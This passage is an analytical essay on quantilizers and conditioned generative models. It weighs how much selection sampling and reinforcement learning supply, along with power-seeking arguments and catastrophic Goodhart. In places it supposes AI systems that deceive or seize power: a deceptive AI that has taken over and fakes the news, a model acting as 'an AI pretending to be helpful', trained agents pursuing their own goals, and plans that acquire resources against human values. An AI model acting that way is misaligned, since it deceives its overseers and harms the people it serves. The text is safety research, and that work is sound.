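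A commenter on Jermyn's first post had the same worry about the two-thousand-year ban. People have reason to think the present world is safe, but a future that is very unlikely to follow from it may more often have come from a different past, such as one where a deceptive AI has already taken over. Jermyn asked why that should be more likely than humans having done something strange. By the formula, the answer depends on which of two tiny probabilities is larger, so neither Jermyn nor the commenter could settle the question by argument alone.

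Asking for a paper from a later decade may need few bits, because ordinary research in 2050 should be better than ordinary research now. In effect, the scientific community will do the selection in the meantime. But if the model assigns a 30% probability to a malign AI having taken over by 2050, then even a typical paper from that year may carry a risk of up to 30%, before anyone asks for an unusually good one. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the method is then safe only if the future was already going to be safe.

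### Keeping the condition mild

To get round this, they consider adding a condition that makes powerful AI less likely, such as a disaster that destroys chip factories or a nuclear war that some safety researchers survive. The disaster needs to be plausible under the model, but not desirable. This reduces the risk from AI built later, but not the risk from a superintelligence that already exists and is faking the news. They also consider training only on data from before a certain date, which would lower m but produce a weaker model.

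Developers could also split a research problem into parts and have the model predict a short period of work on each. The parts have to run in parallel. If developers feed the results back in as though they already existed, the prediction has to account for years of research appearing overnight, and the improbabilities multiply. Feeding results back twice, at 10 bits each time, makes a 20-bit condition, which moves the risk from the middle column of the table to the last one. Many parallel runs also add risk, since a 1% chance of a deceptive author in each of 100 independent runs gives a 63% chance of at least one.

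Finally, developers can ask for less exceptional outputs. Hubinger and colleagues suggest listing increasingly improbable conditions, measuring the quality of the results for each, and stopping when quality no longer improves. Asking for more than the model can produce makes a dangerous author more likely without improving the output. They accept that this approach limits how good the outputs can be, because work beyond the ability of any conceivable human society would almost certainly have an AI author.

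They think work below the ceiling could still be pivotal. Besides producing safety research, a predictor might warn people that a planned AI would ruin the world. In their view, such a warning would be more trustworthy than a favourable prediction, because the model predicts only what observers would see and a deceptive AI could make a ruined world look fine. Short-range predictions could help people find the arguments and actions most likely to slow the race between laboratories. They also mention brain emulation, nano-scale manufacturing, and profitable inventions that would pay for safety work, though they are unsure how the first two would reduce the danger.

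Most of these uses rely on human-like work and would not satisfy Yudkowsky, who demanded an act that stops every other project, but they may help before anyone can perform such an act. One of the authors' examples is a model that predicts a single well-rested researcher in a good mood. A long run of that person's best days could be very valuable. If the best ten days of a 40-year career are about one in a thousand, selecting each one takes ten bits. As with any selection in steps, whether a long run of these days keeps a useful guarantee depends on whether the harm simply adds up from day to day.

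### Whether a prompt is a true condition

A prompt can only condition the model on certain text appearing, but the argument so far assumes that it conditions the model on that text being true. A web page headed "paper from 2050" is nearly always fiction, so a model that predicts well should continue it as fiction. The prompt then hardly raises the probability of success, whatever P(C) is.

Hubinger and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-3.5 and closely related models, all now old. When told to write from a future date, GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" to mean the actual present. Another version often judged newspaper articles inauthentic if they were dated after 2022, even when it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. It was also inconsistent, rejecting an article dated 2050 but accepting it when dated 2100, and it missed obvious clues such as a report of US midterm elections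 in an odd-numbered year. The researchers suspected that the models treated text about the future as fiction, but thought the question needed more study. They suggested labeling all training text with its true date and web address, so that a future date in the label would be stronger evidence of when the text was written than a future date in a headline.

Knowing that something exists is also different from being able to write it. *Conditioning Prompts and Fine Tuning* (Jermyn, 2022) gives the example of a text that begins with the factors of a very large number. Such texts exist, and anyone can check one by multiplication, but a model that cannot factor the number has no efficient way to produce one. Similarly, a model might correctly estimate that 200 experts have a 63% chance of making a scientific discovery within five years, but be unable to do the experts' thinking.

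A commenter on Jermyn's first post objected that a model which simulates entire worlds is science fiction. Real systems find shortcuts. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's shape without simulating how the protein folds. This objection weakens the case for conditioning a model to produce a textbook from the year 4000 more than the case for conditioning it to produce the work of a good researcher on a good day. Conditioning on the textbook may just produce the most likely text the model can write, which would be an imitation of a breakthrough.

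This failure is fairly safe, but premise 1 then applies to the task again. The missing bits still have to come from sampling or training, and the harm bound has to cover them.

### Training as conditioning

Some conditions do not fit into a prompt. Jermyn's example is text that never involves violence, which no fixed set of words can guarantee. Developers could discard every output that breaks the rule, but this takes a lot of compute when few outputs pass. They can also train the model to satisfy the condition, and under some assumptions such training is also a form of Bayesian inference.

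Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, sets out the reasoning, in a thesis that collects work from 2022 and 2023. Reinforcement learning that only maximizes reward would lead the model to produce nothing but the highest-scoring text. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the original model. The best possible result of this training is

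π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where π₀(x) is the original probability of text x, r(x) is its reward, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the reward as evidence. A ban on swearing is the simplest case. It removes every text that contains a curse and leaves the others in their old proportions, which is ordinary conditioning.

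Let the reward be 1 for success and 0 for failure. The formula multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β). For p = 2⁻³⁰, even odds require a factor of about 2³⁰, so β must be about 0.048. Z is then about 2, and each successful text becomes about 2²⁹ times as likely as before. A quantilizer with q = 2⁻²⁹ has the same density ratio, so the same harm bound applies.

In practice, training might never find a success that rare, and it only approximates the formula when it does learn. Training also does not fully determine what the model is conditioned on. A reward for helpfulness might condition it on "this is a very helpful AI" or on "this is an AI pretending to be helpful", and the two could behave very differently in new situations. Hubinger and colleagues considered it plausible but uncertain that models trained on human feedback remain conditioned predictors. Such models often converge on a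 few high-scoring kinds of answer and stop producing others that are just as good, which the formula does not predict. If training has instead produced an agent with its own goal, choosing the condition more carefully gives no protection, because the agent may keep pursuing that goal under any prompt.

Korbak also tested a more direct method in 2023 work. Developers score the training text by how well it fits human preferences, and the model learns from the start to imitate text conditioned on its score. This produced better alignment and more resistance to hostile prompts than the other training objectives Korbak compared. Introducing feedback this early also tended to work better than waiting until fine-tuning. These results show that a model can learn to match its output to a score, but they concern undesirable text such as insults, not research of a quality rarely found in the training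 data.

A decision transformer applies the same idea to rewards. It predicts the reward an output will receive before producing the output, so developers can ask for a particular reward. Hubinger and colleagues note that it can therefore be used as a quantilizer. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* described doing this by conditioning on a reward in the top 5% of those already observed. If developers ask for a reward far above any in the data, they have no data showing what the model will do, and Hubinger and colleagues consider this, if done carelessly, more dangerous than ordinary reinforcement learning.

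The same commenter proposed a gradual route in which the model keeps training on its own outputs while developers continue to ask for the work of a pretty good biologist, and the biology it produces in response slowly improves. Jermyn was not reassured, because a continuous path might also lead from an average human to a very dangerous system. The harm bound also weakens with every round, as it does with retraining on selected outputs, even if each condition is mild.

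*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) proposes a way to at least measure how much conditioning a result takes. It replaces the words in a prompt with numbers that a computer tunes, and counts how many tuned tokens a model needs before it shows a given behaviour. Earlier work had found that larger models tended to need fewer. If the count for excellent research fell, that would suggest mild conditioning was becoming more able to produce it. Developers could also count the tokens needed for dangerous behaviour and compare the two.

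## How much selection sampling and reinforcement learning supply

When conditioning still leaves an outcome unlikely, a lot depends on how many bits sampling and training can add. In January 2022, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued about how far these can go. They did so in the comments on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*

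Steinhardt didn't see why it mattered whether 1% or 0.00000001% of plans were good. He reasoned that anyone who can tell good plans from bad ones can use an optimizer to find good ones, and that the rarer case then takes only 33 bits of optimization instead of 7. He would have been surprised if a method could reach 50 bits and then hit a fundamental obstacle.

Habryka asked how this would work if the only way to judge a plan was to think about its consequences for ten hours. He estimated that finding a single good plan would require checking 100 million, which would take about 100,000 years. His estimate was too low, which favored Steinhardt's position, because the share of plans that are good, 0.00000001%, is 10⁻¹⁰, not 10⁻⁸. The search would require checking ten billion plans on average, which would take about 11 million years.

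Steinhardt replied that evaluators can compare plans as well as sort them into good and bad. In an earlier experiment, people taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by comparing pairs of attempts. They could say which attempt looked more like a backflip long before the robot managed one. Evaluators could also mark the part of a plan that made it unacceptable, and a very capable AI could learn to predict which plans they would approve.

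A combination lock shows how much this kind of guidance can shorten a search. A lock with ten dials of ten digits has ten billion combinations, so a random guess opens it with probability 10⁻¹⁰. Finding the combination takes billions of tries if the only feedback is the lock opening, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, we can set the dials one at a time and need at most 100 tries. At ten hours per try, 100 tries take about six weeks.

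Habryka thought that ranking plans changed the problem but still wouldn't produce 33 bits in a reasonable time if each evaluation took ten hours. He also pointed out that some problems give no sign that a guess is getting closer to the answer. A hash function, for example, turns a text into a short string of digits, and changing one letter of the text scrambles the whole string. When we search for a text with a given hash, a guess that matches half the digits is no closer than any other guess. Checking a guess takes almost no time, but nobody knows a practical way to find a matching text.

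Steinhardt then narrowed his claim to most problems of the kind found in machine learning. Habryka wasn't sure that planning was one of them. A Go program might lose 99.999% of its games against an expert for a structural reason, and its rare lucky wins would not show how to fix that. If one answer in a billion is right and each answer costs a dollar, a right answer costs about a billion dollars, and he didn't expect that price to fall close to a dollar.

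Steinhardt and Habryka were arguing about how much effort it takes to find a good plan. For a quantilizer, going from 7 to 33 bits makes the harm bound 100 million times higher, even if the search takes no effort. Steinhardt thought 33 bits was far too low, and gave a 50% chance that the true requirement was between 1,000 and 100,000 bits. Figures that large may partly come from describing the plan too exactly, as with a page of prose.

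### What independent draws can reach

If one draw succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. All of n independent draws fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np),

where the approximation holds for small p. With 1/p draws, the chance of a success is about 63%. Even odds take about 0.69/p draws, and a 95% chance takes about 3/p.

| Success probability p | Bits | Chance with a million draws | Chance with a billion draws |
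|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in a million | 19.9 | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 29.9 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 33.2 | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 1 in a trillion | 39.9 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

A million draws supply about 20 bits and a billion about 30. Each additional ten bits takes about a thousand times as many draws, so 50 bits would take about a quadrillion. The bottom of Steinhardt's range, 1,000 bits, would take about 10³⁰¹ draws, more than any computer will ever perform. If his estimate of the requirement is right, blind sampling can't meet it, and the search has to be guided.

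The formula can mislead when applied to the average success rate on a set of problems, because the average hides how much the problems differ. If a model has a 1% chance of solving each problem on each try, it will solve about 92% of them within 256 tries. If it always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the others, its average is also 1%, but it will still solve only 1% of them after 256 tries.

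### Measured success rates

Math problems are well suited to measuring p for language models because a program can check the final answer. Researchers sample k answers to each problem and report pass@k, the share of problems with at least one correct answer.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, measured how often Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with about seven billion parameters, solves problems when given more tries. On the 2025 AIME, a difficult American competition for school students, a single answer was right 7.4% of the time. The model solved 16.0% of the problems with 4 tries, 26.4% with 16, 36.9% with 64, and 53.3% with 256.

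If the model had a 7.4% chance on every problem, 64 tries would have solved 99% of them. It solved fewer, so the problems evidently vary greatly in difficulty for the model. Each doubling of the number of tries added one bit of selection and solved another 4% to 10% of the set.

The problems still unsolved after 256 tries may be only slightly harder than the solved ones, or they may be impossible. When 256 tries fail, we can say with 95% confidence only that p, the chance of success on each try, is below about 1.2%, so the problem takes more than about 6.4 bits of selection. The true figure could be far higher, as with the failed search for pivotal acts.

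These numbers also hold only if somebody can pick out the correct answer. Researchers can do this on a benchmark because they have an answer key, but someone with an unsolved problem needs a verifier, and an imperfect verifier will accept some wrong answers.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Sampling has to generate the failed draws every time. Reinforcement learning could instead turn a rare success into a common one, though Habryka doubted it would do so for problems with very small p. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the version that now dominates work on reasoning, the model writes several answers to each training problem, a program marks them right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. The model before this training is called the base model, and its output distribution is the base distribution in the quantilizer argument.

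Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether models trained with reinforcement learning can solve problems that their base models can't, even with many tries. They compared trained and base models on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. For mathematics, they used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and several versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and drew up to 1,024 answers per problem.

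The trained models did better with one try, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of tries grew. In one series, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 try | Training problems, 256 tries | New problems, 1 try | New problems, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
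| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The average success rate rose by a factor of 4.3 (2.1 bits) on the training problems and 2.8 (1.5 bits) on new problems. The share of problems that the model could solve in 256 tries fell slightly. Five other training algorithms produced much the same result after a similar amount of training.

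The base and trained models also solved mostly the same problems. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, one base model solved 23 and its trained counterpart solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved. Yue and colleagues also examined the trained model's answers to two AIME problems and found them typical of the base model's most likely answers.

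Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the models' written reasoning on the hardest problems they had solved. The base model had produced at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 primary-school problems. It had also done so for five of six AIME problems, with a seventh case ambiguous. The programming tests, which are hard to pass by guessing, showed the same pattern.

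*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reached a similar result from the other direction. It examined 29 primary-school problems that a small Qwen model, always choosing the most likely next token, got wrong before training and right afterwards. With random sampling, the model before training answered them correctly 23.5% of the time, and it solved all 29 within 64 tries. Making these answers certain therefore took about two bits on average.

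Chen and colleagues' figures allow a direct comparison between training and sampling:

| Problem set | Base model, 1 try | Base model, best of 2 | Trained model, 1 try | Base model, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% | 76.2% | 77.5% | 96.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% | 38.5% | 39.6% | 78.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 53.3% |

Training helped this model about as much as a second try with a perfect check would have, or roughly one bit. This is still useful in practice because the trained model needs only one try and no answer key. But repeated sampling supplied up to eight bits here, and training recovered only a small part of that.

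### Why rare successes are hard to learn from

The standard training algorithm, GRPO, gives each answer a score relative to the others in its group:

score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If one of eight answers is right, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. Measured in standard deviations from the average, the right answer scores +2.6 and each wrong one −0.4, so training makes the right answer more likely. But if all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and every score is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the reason ordinary training does little for the hardest problems, where new abilities would matter most.

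With p = 2⁻³⁰ and eight answers per visit, the model would have to visit a problem about 134 million times, on average, before the first success. This is a modern form of Habryka's objection. Steinhardt's reply also applies, because training on easier problems may raise the success rate on a hard one until the model produces a correct answer it can learn from. Whether this happens is an empirical question on which the later studies disagree with Yue and colleagues.

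Chen and colleagues argue that a model's 256-try score can fall even when the model has learned something new. Once it solves a problem one time in eight, 256 tries are almost certain to include a success, so further training on that problem can't improve the score. That training can, however, make the model's answers less varied and so make it less likely to solve other problems. When they tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 tries, they found that some became solvable early in training, but that the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

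Some of those gains may be chance. If a model has a 1-in-500 chance of solving a problem on each try, it fails all 256 tries 60% of the time, so a second set of tries would often solve the problem without any training. Chen and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They trained only on problems with no correct answer in eight tries, and the 256-try score rose above the base model's on hard problem sets. In those cases, training could only make the observed wrong answers less likely. A refined version of the method raised the 256-try score on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30, but the gain on the other three problem sets was half a percentage point or less.

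Cai and colleagues trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in three rounds. In each round, they chose 20 problems near the limit of what the model could solve, trained it on a teacher's worked solutions, and then continued with reinforcement learning. Before training, there were 538 cases in which a model failed a test problem on all 256 tries. After training, the models solved 226 of these but failed in 38 cases where they had previously succeeded. The average share of problems solved within 256 tries rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point.

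Their results also include an exception to the pattern Yue and colleagues found. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning without a teacher raised the 256-try score on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the version with a teacher did.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) distinguishes training without outside exploration, which mostly reweights what the model already samples, from training with a teacher or a separate search, which can supply answers the model would not have produced. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model trained on the written reasoning of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of tries. For a quantilizer, training on such outside answers changes the base distribution, and the new distribution needs its own evidence of safety.

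### Longer training and better starting points

Others have suggested that the early experiments stopped too soon. Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in the 2025 paper *ProRL* that long, carefully controlled training can extend what a model can solve. Yue and colleagues' table shows that more steps alone don't achieve this. Chen and colleagues saw the same decline on two sets of hard problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, the one-try score rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the 256-try score fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found that sustained training modestly improved the model's reasoning but improved the formatting of its answers much more.

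The model's starting point may matter as much as the length of training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised both the one-try and the 32-try scores when it started from a partly pretrained model. When the model had first been trained on worked solutions to the same problems, reinforcement learning slightly lowered the 32-try score. The worked solutions may have already supplied the new methods, so that reinforcement learning could only refine them.

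A February 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, treats the question as unresolved. Evidence since then indicates that reinforcement learning can help models solve some problems they had missed in hundreds of samples, but in these experiments it mostly made fairly likely successes more likely. The models were all small by the standards of late 2026, so the results are poor evidence about the largest training runs.

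### Getting more from the base model without training

If the answers are already in the base model, a better sampling method, such as power sampling, might bring them out. Power sampling raises the probability of each complete answer to a fixed power and rescales, which favours answers that were already likely. With a power of 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

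*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested power sampling on three base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On MATH-500, a moderately difficult set, power sampling raised the one-try score by 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points, but the models trained with reinforcement learning remained about 10 points ahead. On the harder AIME problems, it gave no consistent gain for either of the two models tested. Sharpening the base distribution helps when the right answer is already among the more likely ones, which is often not the case for difficult problems.

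Substituting some of a trained model's tokens into the base model's answers worked much better. Zhang and colleagues generated answers with Qwen3-4B-Base, but wherever its most likely next token differed from that of the version trained with reinforcement learning, they used the trained version's token. This changed only about 4% of tokens. On 120 AIME problems with 16 answers each, the base model scored 10.0%, the trained model 19.3% and the mixture 18.4%. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, alone raised its score to 13.2%.

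The replacements were few, but they would drastically weaken a quantilizer's guarantee. A token that isn't the base model's most likely choice has a base probability of at most one half, so using it every time at least doubles the density ratio. The average answer was 6,217 tokens long and contained about 250 such replacements. The mixture is therefore at least 2²⁵⁰ times as likely as the base model to write one of the mixture's typical answers word for word, even though its chance of answering correctly is less than twice the base model's.

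Much of that departure must be harmless wording, such as the opening "Alright", and the true increase in any kind of harm could be tiny. But a bound based on the density ratio can't separate wording from substance. Choosing the better of two base-model answers also at most doubles the success rate, and its density ratio never exceeds 2. Sampling therefore weakens the guarantee far less for a given gain than this kind of training does. Yue and colleagues and Chen and colleagues left out the usual KL penalty in their main experiments, so nothing in the objective kept the trained models close to their starting points.

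### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI's search for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem shows how large a search can now be. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down by reaching infinite speed. The resulting proof shows that it can when a smooth force sets a fluid at rest in motion.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Another model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. An OpenAI researcher estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved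 One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the proof after learning of a method he and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge were using, and that OpenAI denies having seen their work before its release.

Blind sampling would achieve little even with this much computing. If one attempt at a proof takes 100,000 tokens, 130 billion tokens allow 1.3 million attempts, or about 20 bits of selection. Another ten bits at the same price would cost several billion dollars. If each attempt needed ten hours of evaluation, as in Habryka's example, 10,000 agents could make 88,000 attempts in 88 hours. With p = 10⁻¹⁰, their chance of finding a good plan would be about 1 in 114,000.

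However, OpenAI guided the agents' work. It had some groups try to prove that flows stay smooth and others look for a counterexample. It also set them easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved one in about 50 hours, showing that the flow of a frictionless fluid can break down even without an outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. It used its coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. Partway through, it switched the agents to an improved version of the model.

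The easier result showed where to look next, and human mathematicians had already solved other parts of the problem. Quanta Magazine reports that the proof relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built breakdowns out of infinitely many layers of smooth flow. Their method still needed a force that was not smooth, and removing that defect was the remaining step. A rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems prompted OpenAI's effort, and it also suggested that such problems were within reach.

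For these reasons we can't convert 10,000 agents or 130 billion tokens into a value of p. An agent that reads another agent's partial result is no longer drawing from the same distribution, so the formula for independent draws doesn't apply. We could treat the whole campaign as a single draw. Its success would then be surprising if campaigns like it worked less than 5% of the time, which suggests that it needed at most four or five bits of luck. This inference is weak, because OpenAI tried several famous problems and this was the one it announced. To learn how improbable the proof was for one agent, OpenAI would have to run many agents separately, without shared results, and count how often they succeeded, but its account gives no such figure.

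## Whether the danger lies in the strength of optimization or in the proxy

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents searched very hard, but they produced a theorem about fluids, which can do little harm by itself. Some people conclude from cases like this that strong selection is dangerous only when the proxy is wrong. Others think very hard tasks are dangerous whoever attempts them, because most ways to accomplish them involve gaining power.

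The disagreement bears on premise 4 of the quantilizer argument. If the proxy is good enough, the risk given success may be small even when the harm bound is vacuous, unless hard tasks are dangerous in themselves.

### Most of the plans that work

Raemon's *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* paraphrases a conversation with John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher. Wentworth imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Most plans fail. He thinks most of those that work rely on a process that predicts consequences, steers towards a goal, and acquires resources because resources help with almost any goal. This process is fairly simple to specify, but human values are not, so most of these plans acquire resources in ways hostile to them.

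Suppose, for illustration, that each extra bit needed to describe a plan halves its probability, and that making a power-seeking plan respect human values takes 100 extra bits. Hostile versions would then have about 10³⁰ times as much probability as friendly ones.

In Wentworth's argument, the danger lies in the plans themselves, so the AI doesn't have to want anything. A machine that honestly prints a plan likely to work would print a hostile one, and the people who followed it would do the damage.

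Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, added a calculation in the comments. In his example, an agent changes one pixel on a 100 by 100 grid at each of 50 steps. One first move ends all further choice, while another leaves 10,000⁴⁹, or 10¹⁹⁶, possible histories. If every ranking of complete histories counts equally, the move that keeps those options open is better under almost all of them. Turner has proved similar results for a broad class of environments, and they are the most rigorous support for the idea that keeping power is better for most goals.

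But all these figures depend on how we count plans. A quantilizer that selects from a careful cancer researcher's plans would choose mostly among ideas about cells and drugs rather than among all possible plans. Wentworth's ratio could still hold among the rare human plans that succeed, but counting arbitrary plans can't establish that.

The danger also depends on which actions the AI can take, as the commenter tailcalled pointed out in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* If an AI can only choose a mixture of chemicals to inject into a patient, one possible solution is a mixture containing nanobots that seize power and then research a cure. But that mixture is far more complicated than a drug, so it probably takes up much less of the search space. If the AI instead writes a program that runs on a server, it needs a good deal of influence over people before it can treat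 any patient, and gaining more is then a small step.

Donald Hobson, another commenter, imagined a computer with unlimited computing power that tries every arrangement of 100 atoms in an accurate simulation to find the smallest one that works as a logic gate. This search is very strong, but it seems safe because the simulation contains only those atoms and a fixed test. Hobson thought that the same search over much larger arrangements could find one containing a computer that runs an AI. His example is good evidence that strength alone doesn't make a search dangerous.

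### How reliable a check has to be

People could also search a dangerous list and reject the bad plans. Suppose that a fraction p of the plans are good, and that a check accepts every good plan but also accepts bad ones at a rate f. Out of N plans, it accepts pN good ones and (1 − p)fN bad ones. The share of accepted plans that are good is therefore

p / (p + (1 − p)f),

which is close to p/(p + f) when p is small. The check has to be wrong less often than good plans occur.

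| Bad plans for each good one | Bad plans the check accepts | Share of accepted plans that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 99.99% |
| 1 billion | 1 in a million | 0.1% |
| 1 billion | 1 in a trillion | 99.9% |
| 10⁵⁰ | 1 in a million | 1 in 10⁴⁴ |

The first and last rows come from an exchange between Jacob Steinhardt and the commenter JBlack. Steinhardt saw little difference between 7 and 33 bits of selection. He also objected to the idea that a way of telling good plans from bad would work with 100 bad plans for each good one but not with 10⁵⁰. JBlack replied that any such method has some error rate. If that rate is one in a million, the first case yields 10,000 good plans for each bad one that gets through, while the second yields 10⁴⁴ bad plans for each good one.

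Steinhardt answered that this reasoning would put a fixed limit on how many bits anyone could produce. A check that wrongly accepts one bad plan in 128 could never supply more than 7 bits. In practice, people check again and combine several sources of information. If the errors were independent, nine checks that each accept one bad plan in a million would together accept one in 10⁵⁴. Even if there were 10⁵⁰ bad plans for each good one, 99.99% of the accepted plans would be good.

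JBlack objected that the checks' errors aren't independent. If one bad plan in a trillion exploits a mistake that every available check shares, adding more checks can't bring f, the fraction of bad plans accepted, below 10⁻¹². With 10⁵⁰ bad plans for each good one, the accepted plans would still include 10³⁸ bad ones for each good one. JBlack suspected that complex problems need many more checks and many more kinds of check.

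If there were a billion bad plans for each good one, the same shared mistake would hardly matter, since 99.9% of the accepted plans would still be good. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, argued more generally that the constants matter more than the trend. The checks only have to be good enough to find one plan that deals with the danger from AI, not to work for every problem.

A bad plan can either do nothing or do harm, and JBlack thought this distinction was the real problem. Suppose that for each good plan there are a thousand that reach the goal harmfully and 10⁵⁰ that achieve nothing. If a reliable test removes the useless plans, a check that accepts one harmful plan in a million leaves one harmful plan for every thousand good ones. The useless plans lengthen the search but don't make it dangerous. If a billion plans reach the goal harmfully for each good one, the same check leaves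 a thousand harmful plans for each good one.

The risk therefore depends on what share of working plans are harmful and how often the check misses the harm. JBlack expected harmless solutions to become rare faster than harmful ones as problems grow more complex, because a complex world offers more ways to do unexpected damage. This is a testable form of Wentworth's claim. It is plausible for running a company or a country, but much less plausible for designing a logic gate.

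### Selecting on a noisy score

The calculation so far assumes that a check either accepts or rejects. Most proxies are scores with errors of different sizes, and whether stronger selection helps depends on how the largest errors compare with the largest real differences in quality. Write the score as

U = V + X,

where V is the true value and X is the error. A distribution is light-tailed if extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast, as with the normal distribution. It is heavy-tailed if they become rare more slowly than that, as with the largest gains and losses on financial markets.

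The next table shows the results of selecting the top fraction 2⁻ⁿ of options by score. The true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error is independent of them. In one column, the error has the same normal distribution. In the other, it is at least 1 and exceeds any x ≥ 1 with probability 1/x³.

| Bits of selection | Average true value, normal errors | Average true value, heavy-tailed errors |
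|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.39 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 3.51 | 0.03 |
| 30 | 4.36 | 0.003 |

At three bits, the two proxies work about equally well. At 30 bits, selecting with the first still yields excellent options, while selecting with the second yields options about as good as a random pick. With the second proxy, an error above 50 happens once in 125,000 draws, but a true value above 50 has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁴⁵. Almost every option that scores above 50 therefore does so because of error, and its score is nearly useless for estimating its true value.

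Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved general versions of both results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They keep only the options whose score clears a threshold, as a quantilizer does, and raise the threshold without limit. If the error is independent of the true value and sufficiently light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit. If the error is independent but heavy-tailed, and the true value has a much lighter tail, the average returns to what it was before any selection, an outcome they call catastrophic Goodhart. The selected options are then no better or worse, on average, than random ones.

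They also examined the KL penalty that developers use to keep a trained model close to the original. With heavy-tailed errors, a model can get an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the original stays as small as we like. In the example with 1/x³, an error above 1,000 has a probability of one in a billion. A model that produces such outputs 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the original raises its average score by more than 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.15 nats, which is below the maximum of 0.19 for picking the better of two samples. But it produces those outputs ten million times as often as the original does. Taylor's kind of limit, a cap on the density ratio, would rule this out, which is a good reason to prefer it to a KL penalty when rare outputs could be disastrous.

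To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested one small and one medium-sized reward model, both trained to predict human ratings. The models' scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts from a language model mostly looked light-tailed. The researchers also used an optimizer to search for sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored only modestly higher, and the language model would almost never have written it. They could not search all of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so heavier tails could still exist.

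But light tails alone don't make selection safe. Leo Gao and colleagues had earlier found in an experiment that optimizing against small reward models eventually lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because the errors depend on the true value. In their simple example, the true values are again normal with standard deviation 1. The score is exact for options more than one standard deviation from the mean, but has a normal error with standard deviation 2 for the mediocre options in between. The error averages zero at every level of quality.

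If we select only options that score above 6, about one option in 800 passes because it is mediocre but has a large enough error in its favor, while only about one in a billion is really that good. The mediocre options that pass outnumber the excellent ones by more than a million to one, so the average true value of the selected options is only about 0.4. This average stays below 1 however high we raise the threshold. A designer who had confirmed that the proxy was unbiased and light-tailed would not have expected this.

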